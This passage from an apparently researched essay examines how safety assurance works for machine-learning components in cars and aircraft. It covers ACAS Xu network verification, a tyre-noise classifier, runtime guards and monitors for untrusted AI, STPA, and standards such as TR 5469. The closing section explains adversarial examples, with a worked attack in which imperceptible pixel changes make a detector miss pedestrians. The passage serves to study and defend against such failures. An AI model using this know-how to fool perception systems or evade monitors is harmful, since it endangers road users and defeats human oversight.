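In the methods described in the last two sections, system engineers study the road and its hazards, derive a requirement, such as a maximum miss rate at 50 metres, and hand it to a machine-learning team, which then shows that the detector meets it. Rueß and Burton designed their two categories around this handover, but they also call the categories closely inter-related and describe the many sources of uncertainty in an AI system as "entangled". The case against separate assurance builds on this admission. On this view, neither team can finish its work without the other's results.

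The National Academies, for example, describe choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. Suppose the hazard analysis allows the detector to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, but its miss rate levels off at one in 200 as training data is added. The engineers can add a radar, or lower the car's top speed so that the detector processes more images of each person before the car must brake. Either change, made because of a weakness in the technique, alters what the system engineers require of the detector.

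How a car responds to uncertainty also links the two. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may make the object recognisable, and at night it could turn up its headlights. The number of detector errors that is acceptable at 100 metres therefore depends on how cautious the controller is, and the right amount of caution depends on how reliably the detector estimates its own uncertainty.

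A defender of separate assurance can reply that engineers renegotiate requirements in every complex product. For example, if a supplier's brakes cannot meet the required stopping distance, the system engineers revise their design, and each team then has a fixed requirement to meet. The objection is more serious if nobody can write the requirement for a learned component without referring to how it learns.

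### Do training data replace the specification?

The National Academies write that in traditional design each component has a written functional specification, whereas a learning component's specification is a set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every camera image combined with every laser scanner reading. On this account, the technique causes the gap in the specification. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives some support to this account, describing functions that use machine learning as less "specification-driven" than others and listing the lack of a specification in advance among the problems of verifying them.

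The opposing account reverses cause and effect, and holds that developers turned to machine learning because nobody could specify the task. TR 5469 supports this account too. Its introduction notes that engineers often use AI for phenomena too complex to have a scientific model. When the relationship between inputs and outputs is well understood, they can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it is compatible with functional safety requirements.

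One way to test the accounts is to change the task and the technique one at a time. Suppose a team trains a network to warn the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit, using the car's speed and the limit as inputs. The full specification is "warn if the speed is greater than the limit". The team can generate as many training examples as it likes and check every answer against that rule, so using machine learning does not by itself remove the specification.

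Even if hand-written rules replaced the network for finding pedestrians, the programmer would still need a definition of a pedestrian, as in Kuwajima and colleagues' example of people carrying umbrellas. This supports the view that the difficulty comes from the task.

However, the claim that nobody can specify the task is true only of recognition, the step from pixels to "pedestrian". People can specify the outcome they want. For SMIRK, for example, Borg and colleagues set a maximum miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres and could test the detector against it. Developers also don't always choose learning because they have to, and may choose it because it performs better or costs less than writing rules.

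Learning also makes it easier to overlook a case that the task leaves unspecified. A programmer who writes rules for cyclists and pedestrians will probably notice that someone pushing a bicycle fits neither, but a network can be trained without anyone deciding how to classify that person. Even if the labellers disagree, as in the earlier example, the network will still produce an answer, and people may never learn that the question was open.

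The National Academies propose writing specifications for the data themselves. For each scenario and each learned component, designers would state how much training data they need and which "dimensions of variability" the data must cover, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. An entry might specify 2,000 images of wheelchair users at night, at distances of 10 to 50 metres. The wheelchair users, the darkness and the distances come from the task, and would also belong in a test plan for hand-written rules. The number 2,000 comes from the technique, since another network might need only 500. Engineers can distinguish these parts, but they must consider both to judge whether the entry is adequate.

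The assumption about inputs that lie between training examples raises the same problem. According to the National Academies, safety depends on a form of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples receives an answer between theirs. If the detector has learned from a pedestrian at 20 metres and another at 30, it should place a similar figure halfway between them at about 25. This can fail because the network reacts sharply to tiny changes in the image, or because the correct answer itself changes sharply. For example, a few pixels of a shoe beside a parked van may be the only sign that a child is about to step out, and a perfectly smooth network might ignore them. The machine-learning team can study how smoothly the network responds, and the system engineers can study where small visual details matter, but both results are needed to show whether the assumption is safe.

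### When the safeguard is itself learned

The main safeguard on the task side is to restrict a car to the conditions it can handle, called its operational design domain. This works only if the car can detect when it has left that domain. According to the National Academies, designers build a detector by collecting examples of all the ways the system could leave the domain, aiming to "surround" the domain with them. They then train a classifier to decide whether the car is inside or outside. Like any other learned component, the classifier makes errors.

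Suppose a fleet of cars has a million dangerous encounters with pedestrians, 2% of them in fog too thick for the system. The pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 in clear air, or 980 people, and one in five in thick fog. A learned fog detector recognises 95% of the foggy encounters and keeps the system from driving in them. The cars drive through the other 1,000 and miss 200 people, which raises the total by about a fifth. A safety case that covered only clear air would leave out those 200 people.

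The result is worse if both detectors fail on the same images. Patchy fog might hide a person at the roadside yet leave most of the picture clear enough for the fog detector to pass it. If the pedestrian detector missed three people in five in the fog that the fog detector overlooks, there would be 600 additional misses instead of 200. The engineers could make the fog detector more sensitive, but it would raise more false alarms in clear air, and a car that keeps stopping at the side of the road creates a new hazard. The National Academies describe the challenge as catching essentially all departures from the domain while keeping false alarms acceptable.

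Testing cannot fully establish how good such a detector is. Its measured error rate is valid only if the test examples represent the conditions that will lie outside the domain in practice, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment. Detectors for unfamiliar objects can also miss them because they compare the network's internal representation of a new object with those of known objects, and networks learn only the features that their training task requires. For example, a network that has learned to recognise people by their outline may represent a cardboard figure outside a shop in the same way as a living person, in which case the detector will not flag the figure as unfamiliar.

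Task and technique are not always linked in this way, though. Developers can enforce a geographical boundary with a map and positioning system, rule out night driving with a clock, and measure visibility in fog with an optical instrument. None of these needs a trained model. If developers define the domain by conditions that conventional instruments can check, the restriction holds whatever weaknesses the pedestrian detector has. But no simple instrument detects roadworks or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, so a domain that excludes them still depends on learned perception.

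### Driving with a single network

The handover also assumes that there is a perception component to receive the requirement. In the derivation described earlier, perception had to produce a description of the road from which the controller would keep the car safe. An end-to-end driving model has no such intermediate description. A single network takes in sensor data and produces driving actions, and developers train the whole of it from data. Only the requirement on the complete system remains:

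drive(S) ⊆ S

This has the same form as the safety goal for emergency braking, but engineers can no longer split it into a requirement on perception and a requirement on control.

Suppose the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. With separate components, engineers can check the log to see whether perception reported the pedestrian. If it did, they look at the controller. With a single network, the log shows only that the car did not brake. Developers can train the network to report pedestrians as an additional output, but this does not guarantee that its braking depends on that output. The effects of retraining are also harder to limit, because it may change any part of the driving, not only perception.

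*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) sets out an assurance case for such a model, Wayve's AV2.0. The team, from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, uses Assurance 2.0, a method of building assurance cases in which developers must record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and then either answer them or accept them as remaining risk.

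The argument begins with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace this with the more testable claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the case into requirements, testing and operation, and divide these into 15 stages such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, developers must justify five things:

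- **Material:** the documents and data that go into the stage or come out of it.
- **Method:** the procedures that people follow.
- **Machine:** the tools they use.
- **People:** whether those responsible have the right skills.
- **Environment:** the organisation's policies and working conditions.

Developers must also show how they measured the quality of each, for a total of at least 150 smaller arguments. The requirements describe where the car may drive and how it must behave, but set no separate target for perception. A scoring system assesses the data sets used for training and testing. After deployment, the operator monitors the fleet, investigates incidents, repeats tests when the model changes, and updates the safety case.

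The framework shows that engineers can organise a case for an end-to-end model without dividing its challenges between task and technique. A data set appears under "material" beside the written requirements. But the case study presents only three parts of the case, and most of the evidence it lists is documents, such as review reports and testers' CVs. Chen and colleagues report no accident rate or test result for AV2.0, so the study does not show that the finished argument would justify confidence in the car. The argument also addresses the semantic gap only through the side claim that the requirements are complete and correct.

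The distinction also remains when a single network drives the car. Low sun can blind the cameras whether or not the car has a separate detector, and engineers can still ask whether another driver with the same images would have stopped. But they can no longer trace a failure to one part of the software or test a requirement for that part separately.

### Guarding a component that nobody trusts

Engineers who cannot assure a learned component by itself can try to build a system that stays safe when the component is wrong. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend this approach in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They contrast "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI". They argue that testing is never enough for a critical system,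 because engineers must also know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need. Engineers can know this about traditional software but not about a large network, so Bloomfield and Rushby advise treating the network as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs.

The checks come from guards, which, like the monitor described earlier, are simpler components that can block or override the network's output. Bloomfield and Rushby want several layers of defence, so that no single failure causes an accident. Guards work best where an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, an AI system may need a lot of computation to plan a day's deliveries, but a short conventional program can confirm that no van has to be in two places at once.

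On the road, a guard can likewise use ordinary physics to calculate whether the car will stop before it reaches a person, but it needs accurate information about where the person is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, note that autonomous vehicles use learned perception to build their model of the world, and hold that nobody can assure that model's accuracy. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, a guard that relies on it will approve a dangerous plan.

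The guard therefore needs its own view of the road, which usually requires more machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that the learned parts then need some assurance too. They try to reduce how much each part must be trusted, for example by making the guard's perception different from the main system's.

How much a guard helps depends on why the main system fails. If the main network and the guard each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But if they use the same camera and glare causes half of the misses in each, both will miss at least one pedestrian in 200, 50 times as many. A differently trained network on the same camera may catch errors due to the technique, but only another sensor will help against glare.

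Engineers need the distinction to choose the right guard, which weakens the argument that guards are a reason to drop it. Guards can also restore a division that an end-to-end model removed. If a team adds a separate pedestrian detector to check AV2.0's braking, the system again has a perception component with its own requirement.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking becomes harder as AI provides more of a system. A general language model that writes letters or software has no single purpose from which to derive hazards, and people may recognise a good answer only when they see it. Developers of such models tend to rely on training them to behave well. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the wrong response because training leaves a huge number of individually rare defects. They call for external checks on these models too. Their 2025 paper is a short position statement and does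 not measure how well guards perform.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the two researchers who ran the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, focuses less on individual components. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, she treats accidents as failures of control. An accident can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in a way that nobody restrained. Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps.

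Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For emergency braking, the loss is a pedestrian's death, and the hazard is a car too close to a person to stop. They then draw the control structure, which includes everyone and everything that gives commands or receives feedback. Here it contains the braking software, the driver, the manufacturer that updates the software and the regulator that approves it. Next, they ask when a command would be dangerous. They consider the omitted, unjustified and incorrect braking that Molloy and McDermid's prompts cover, and also braking too late or releasing the brakes too soon. Finally, they work out how each dangerous command could come about.

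A central idea in the last step is the process model, which is a controller's picture of the thing it controls. The braking software has one, and so does a driver who believes that the software is switched on. Many accidents happen because such a picture is wrong. The analysis can trace one dangerous command, a failure to brake, to very different causes:

| Why the car did not brake | What could help |
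|---|---|
| Low sun hid the pedestrian from the camera | A radar, or no use in low sun |
| The network misread a clear image | Better training, or another kind of detector |
| A learned fog detector left the system on in fog | An instrument that measures visibility directly |
| The network was 60% confident, and the controller ignored anything below 70% | A controller that slows down when in doubt |
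| The driver expected the car to brake, and the designers expected the driver to | A clearer division of work, and better warnings |

The clearest example for critics of separate assurance is the case with the 60% confidence score. The network may meet its requirement, because its answers with that score are right 60% of the time. The controller may also meet its requirement, which is not to brake hard on weak evidence. The car still hits the pedestrian, and tests of either component alone would have found nothing wrong.

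The cases of low sun and the misread image count against this view. STPA identifies the dangerous command without determining whether the task or the technique caused it, but engineers must know which before they can choose a remedy. STPA also produces no probabilities, so it cannot by itself show that a car meets a numerical target for risk. Chen and colleagues give it a limited role, using it with Leveson's related method for studying accidents to analyse incidents once cars are on the road.

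### Rating the technology and its use

TR 5469 suggests a compromise between assuring the model and assuring the whole system. It rates the AI technology on one scale and the way the system uses it on another, then combines the ratings into a qualitative overview of risk. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies a scheme of this kind and explains the ratings. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety techniques, Class II technology only partly, and Class III technology not at all. The usage scale has six levels, from A1 to D. At A1, the AI works inside a safety system and makes automated decisions about that system's functions. At D, the AI is not part of the safety function, and the designers have separated and restricted it so that it cannot affect that function.

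The AI in the hydrogen system is at level D. The model predicts how leaking gas will spread through an enclosed space and shows the result to the operators, while a separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic. Because the shutdown does not depend on the model, the designers can apply existing measures to reduce risk and even let the model keep learning during operation.

Leveson's approach gives a reason to doubt this rating. The operators are also controllers, and the AI supplies part of their picture of the plant. If the AI shows clean air where there is gas, an operator might walk into the gas before the shutdown acts. Level D is justified for the shutdown function, but it does not show that the AI has no effect on safety.

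TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. The British standards body BSI's notice of the proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, explains that existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The work has since split into three parts. Part 1 covers the requirements, and the German standards body DIN lists it in *Artificial intelligence* as a project begun in February 2025. Part 2 will give guidance, and Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will contain examples of application. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

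The grid helps engineers decide when they can tolerate a poorly understood technology. It does less to answer the objection that task and technique are inseparable, because its scales do not correspond to task and technique. The usage level measures how much authority the AI has, not how hard its job is. For example, a learned emergency brake that makes its own decisions would be at level A1 both on SMIRK's empty country road and in a crowded city.

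Instead, the technology class reflects the difficulty of the task. The same network design might belong in Class II when it approximates a known formula, because engineers can check its outputs against the formula, but in Class III when it must recognise everyone who might step into a street. Engineers must therefore consider the technique and the task together before they can assign a class.

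## Evidence from systems with mainly one kind of difficulty

If task and technique are separate sources of difficulty, some systems should combine a completely specified task with a technique that is hard to assure, and others should combine an open-ended task with a technique that people understand. Several real systems come close to one of these combinations.

### A collision-avoidance table turned into networks

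ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn. The choice depends on the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), both aircraft's speeds, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. Developers calculated the best advisory for each combination in advance, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored the results in tables of more than two gigabytes. The tables may be too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce them in under three megabytes.

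Unlike driving on an open road, this task has a table to check the network against. The network's answer at any table entry is correct if it matches the entry, so a mismatch is due to the technique. Whether the table itself gives good advice is a question about the task.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of the networks with a formal verification tool they had built. The tool searches for an input that violates a property, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Each network has 300 on-or-off units, and the tool avoids checking most combinations of their states by considering a unit's two states separately only when it can't make progress otherwise. After it had done this for about 10% of the units, the rest often had only one possible state.

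| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
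| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time ran out |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The checks that finished took about ten days of computing altogether. The violation in the last row revealed an input on which the network disagreed with the table of correct answers, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks because they sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder was far away and slow. The team later accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. So even with a table of correct answers, someone had to decide whether a violation meant that the network was faulty or that the property was unrealistic.

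These proofs have since become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu property and a network, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved every pair, typically within seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47. A year earlier, six tools had solved one of these pairs in 1.4 to 18 seconds (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

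The verification tools can be wrong. In the 2026 contest, three of the 13 tools received penalties on the ACAS Xu networks for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. *Reluplex* used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this left its results without a full guarantee. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

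### What the proofs left out

Ten properties cover only a small part of what the tables specify. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the entries that give "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those that require a turn. Most entries require no turn, so a network can score well on average and still do badly when the aircraft is in danger. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between versions, since the tables use ten steps for the time to loss of vertical separation and the networks use nine.

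Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables, and four of them failed on at least one table. The comparison with the 2017 results is not exact, because two of the four properties concern scores, which the new method does not store, and the other two originally applied to a single network each. But the counterexamples are real table entries, so either the tables give poor advice there or the properties do not describe what the designers wanted. The researchers ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth about the system. The task therefore has a small semantic gap, although it seemed to have none.

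A property of a single answer is also weak evidence about a whole encounter, in which the aircraft moves and receives a new advisory every second. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined complete encounters by working backwards. They started from every situation in which two aircraft at the same altitude are less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and whether a network would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until they ran out of possible predecessors or reached a normal starting position. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite. They then replayed any collisions on the original networks without rounding.

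The search usually found a real collision within a minute, although the researchers had assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. The researchers could prove safety only for restricted speeds, and only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. One proof, in which the aircraft's own speed was 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Another, with both aircraft at fixed speeds of about 200 feet per second, took a minute.

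Random simulation would have been a poor substitute. In encounters where the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced 0.07 collisions on average, so a team would have had to run about 14 batches to expect one collision.

Some of these collisions may not be due to the networks. In one, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range, and they still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range might prevent this, which would mean changing the specification. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, so this looks like a weakness in how the networks receive their inputs. The study ran only the networks, so it does not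 show whether the original tables would have caused the same collisions.

### Correcting or replacing the networks

If the correct answers are known, developers can also correct the network's mistakes individually. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center ran networks on every entry of a table and stored each entry that a network got wrong in a separate correction table. In operation, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every entry, although a worse network requires a larger correction table.

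The tests used two simplified, open-source systems related to the real one, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The sizes below are in mebibytes, each slightly more than a million bytes.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 | 221.4 |
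| Size of a plain list of advisories, one byte per entry | 2.1 | 34.8 |

The last row follows from the number of entries and is not from the study. It shows that for these reduced systems, a plain list of the best advisories would take less space than the networks and their corrections together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the system for climbs and descents to about 20 mebibytes, but a list could also be stored more compactly. The networks might be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, whose tables are far larger, but Christensen and colleagues did not build that system.

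The guarantee also applies only at the table entries. Real distances and angles fall between them, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest entry. The original design instead blended the values of neighbouring entries. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every entry meets EASA's objective of a quantified limit on errors on new inputs, because no errors remain at the entries. They leave a guarantee for measurements between entries to future work.

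Developers can also avoid the problem by not using a network. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) ask whether engineers could overcome the obstacles to certification by choosing a suitable learning technique. Their overview shows that linear models are easy to interpret but perform poorly on complex tasks, which is the same trade-off that Rueß and Burton describe.

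For ACAS Xu, a simpler technique has few drawbacks. Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the aircraft's situation. When two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of space because neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and the researchers confirmed that the result matches the original at every entry. To check a property, a program combines the diagram with a second one that describes violations and tests whether any situation satisfies both.

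The diagrams become about 1.5 million lines of generated code, which nobody could review by reading, so a complete comparison with the tables replaces review. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams ran in 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The diagrams' main limitation is that they store only the best advisory, not the scores for the others. ACAS Xu needs those scores to choose between turns when several aircraft approach at once, so the diagrams handle only one intruder.

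Comparing every entry was therefore enough to establish whether the networks matched the tables, and it made most questions about the networks' opacity irrelevant. It did not show that the tables prevent collisions. The approach also works only when there are few enough possible inputs to check. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible grey images of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, and no one has labelled them. Verification tools can still prove statements about sets of images, but the best tool in the 2026 contest solved only 160 of 200 problems on one set of image networks.

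### Listening for a wet road

By contrast, engineers can inspect the technique used in a system that judges road conditions from tyre noise, but the system's environment is hard to describe. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) presents the system's assurance case, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Porsche. Microphones in the wheel housings record road noise, and a learned classifier decides whether the surface is dry, meaning that nothing lies between tyre and road. The car then adjusts its suspension or spoiler, for example, to suit the available grip.

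If the classifier reports "dry" on a wet road, the car may rely on grip that it does not have, whereas reporting "not dry" on a dry road only makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. The safety requirement therefore covers only the first mistake. Unlike an emergency brake, this system has a safe answer, so the designers could make it lean towards "not dry". It combines predictions from several microphones and several moments before reporting "dry", and it reports "not dry" whenever the predictions conflict.

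ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. An earlier version of the tyre-noise system needed only ordinary quality management because the car strictly limited how far the classifier could influence its behaviour. The developers wanted to relax those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. This raised the requirement to ASIL B, although neither the road nor the learning method had to change.

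The method compares each recording with a typical example. Software turns the recording into a set of numerical features, and training produces one prototype for a dry road and one for a road that is not dry. A formula adjusts the dry prototype to the current driving situation. The classifier labels a new recording "dry" if it lies within a set distance of the adjusted prototype, and "not dry" otherwise. The prototypes have the same form as the processed recordings, so acoustic experts can judge whether the dry one resembles the sound of a dry road.

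The geometry also limits how sharply the answer can change. Let x be the features of a recording, p the dry prototype, and d the distance between two points. If noise changes x to x′, then:

|d(x′, p) − d(x, p)| ≤ d(x′, x)

The distance to the prototype cannot change by more than the features change. Suppose the classifier reports "dry" up to a distance of 2.0, and a wet road produces a distance of 2.4. If the prototype stays the same, no change to the features smaller than 0.4 can turn the answer into "dry". A comparable guarantee for a neural network would require a verification tool. The distance guarantee covers only the features, so engineers still had to show that processing the sound does not give wet and dry roads similar features.

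In their argument for ASIL B, Burton and colleagues followed ISO 26262 for the hardware and ordinary software. For the classifier, they argued that they understood its environment well enough, that the method suited the job, that the training data covered the critical conditions, and that the trained classifier performed well and would cope with changes such as a different vehicle. They supported these claims with expert analysis, simulated noise, structured tests, and drives on test tracks and public roads.

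Covering the environment was the hardest part. The sound depends on the tyre's rubber, pressure and dimensions, on the road surface, and on how the sound travels to the microphone. Ten such properties with five values each would give almost 10 million combinations, and testing each for one minute would take more than 18 years. The team's own list of combinations was also too long to test, even though the system has only two possible outputs.

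The team used expert judgement to shorten the list of tests. For example, they tested only the largest and smallest tyres, and left out combinations of properties they had no reason to think would interact. Their choice of technique made it easier to defend skipping the medium tyres, because a classifier without sudden jumps in its output is unlikely to fail only at some medium size. But the shortened list may miss interactions the experts did not expect, so the team looked for unexplained results in road tests and used them to correct the list.

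The inspectable method also had weaknesses. With only one prototype for dry roads, it could not cope with completely new types of surface. In some situations the adjustment moved the dry prototype closer to wet-road sounds, which made the dangerous mistake more likely. Inspection revealed this, and the developers could write requirements to counter it.

Burton and colleagues consider the assurance case convincing but recommend that a qualified outside party evaluate it. They leave open how detailed the list of conditions must be, what error rate is acceptable, and how much testing is enough. They also report no rate of false "dry" results, so readers cannot compare the classifier with a numerical target. The approach should carry over to other tasks that, unlike pedestrian detection, have few features and a safe default answer.

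### Estimating the charge of a battery

The more recent *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) covers a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from only its voltage, current and temperature. If the network underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin. The task is still much narrower than driving. The system has no camera or radar, so the researchers applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but did not need ISO 21448.

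Skoglund and colleagues add a simple monitor without AI, which checks voltage and temperature and can block the neural network's estimate before the battery overheats. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. The researchers stress that the design works only if the monitor can intervene for every way the network might fail. Otherwise, the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements.

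They tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. A computer stores each measurement as 64 binary digits, and the team held one digit at a time at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and then temperature. When they held digits at 0, the temperature data changed the most but affected the estimates the least. The size of an input fault was a poor guide to its effect because the network gives its inputs different weights, which nobody can easily read.

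The effect also depended on the battery's charge. The software scales every measurement to between 0 and 1. Fixing the eleventh binary digit at 1 does nothing to a value of 0.6, where that digit is already 1, but turns 0.4 into 1.6. For voltage, this fault mattered only below about 44% charge, so a test on a full battery would have missed it. A range check would catch 1.6. Fixing the same digit at 0 turns 0.8 into 0.2, which is within the permitted range, so the monitor would have to compare it with other signals or earlier measurements to detect the fault.

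These experiments show that the system needs a check on its inputs, but Skoglund and colleagues leave evaluation of the proposed monitor to future work. The monitor also uses voltage, the input whose faults disturbed the network most. If both use the same sensor, a fault in it could affect the monitor too. The training data cover only six discharge cycles, although the main hazard arises while the battery is charging. The researchers did not test the same faults on a conventional estimator, which also depends on these sensors, so the study cannot show how much of the sensitivity is specific to the network.

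A bounded task therefore made a simple safeguard possible but did not provide the missing evidence. The design should suit other components where a few basic measurements reveal danger. Bloomfield and Rushby's work on guards showed that a driving monitor usually has no such measurements and needs its own perception of the road.

### False braking without learned perception

Emergency braking systems that rely on radar and hand-written rules have an open-ended task but not the problems of a trained network. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but often measures height poorly. A stopped car, a manhole cover and an overhead sign all approach at the moving car's speed, and large metal objects return strong echoes, so the system has to decide from limited information which of them is in the way.

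Suppose a radar can misjudge an object's height by up to 6 degrees. At 100 km/h, a car with the reaction time and dry-road braking used earlier needs about 63 metres to stop. At that distance, 6 degrees corresponds to 6.6 metres, so the radar can't distinguish a sign 5 metres above it from an obstacle on the road. It can do so only within about 48 metres, which is too late to stop for a real obstacle. Any method that uses the same single echo must risk either false braking or a collision. At 50 km/h the car needs only 18 metres to stop, so the radar can distinguish the two in time.

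In 2015, Honda recalled Acura MDX and RLX cars in the United States because their automatic braking system could mistake metal fences or guardrails for obstacles and brake unexpectedly. It is unclear whether any part of the software was learned, so the recall is not firm evidence about systems without learning. However, a hand-written rule that brakes for strong echoes near the car's path could make the same mistake.

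Honda's remedy was a software update, which makes it less clear that the difficulty was inherent in the task. If new rules could distinguish a guardrail from an obstacle using the same radar, the echoes contained enough information and the old rules used it badly. But the update may instead have made the system less likely to brake for anything, reducing false braking at the risk of missing real obstacles. To tell these explanations apart, engineers would need the rates of both errors before and after the update, on the same roads.

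A camera can supply some of the information that radar lacks, and a learned detector is a common way to interpret its images. Even a very good detector may not be enough, because harmless metal objects are so common. If the radar flags 1,000 of them for every real obstacle and the detector wrongly confirms one in 1,000, about half of all braking would still be false. Adding the detector would remove most of the false alarms caused by the radar's limits, but the remaining ones would depend on a trained network, so assessing them would require the evidence that such a network needs.

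## Failures whose source is disputed

With ACAS Xu and the tyre-noise classifier, engineers could usually tell which difficulties came from the task, because either the task or the technique contributed little. Both sides of the debate cite three other kinds of failure as evidence: models that are fooled by images someone has slightly altered for that purpose, models that do worse in new surroundings, and language models that invent facts. For each, one can check whether a person or another method does better with the same input, and whether more data or a clearer definition of a correct answer would remove the error.

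### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as the image with faint pixel changes that made a detector miss a pedestrian in plain view. The National Academies note that stickers and other changes to real objects can also fool vision systems, so an attacker does not need access to the camera's data.

The technique seems to be at fault for adversarial examples, because a person can still read the altered image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause is instead "non-robust features" in the data. These patterns help to predict the right answer, but a tiny change can reverse them and people cannot make sense of them.

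A simplified example shows how a pattern can be both useful and fragile. Suppose that each of an image's 10,000 pixels is on average one unit brighter than normal when a pedestrian is present and one unit darker when the road is empty, on a scale of 256 units. Random variation of about 50 units per pixel hides this difference from people. If a network adds up all the pixels, the differences total 10,000 units, while the random variation adds up to only 50 × √10,000 = 5,000 units, so the network gets about 98% of the images right. An attacker can darken every pixel of a pedestrian image by two units without anyone noticing. This changes the average difference from +1 to −1, and the network now misses about 98% of the pedestrians.

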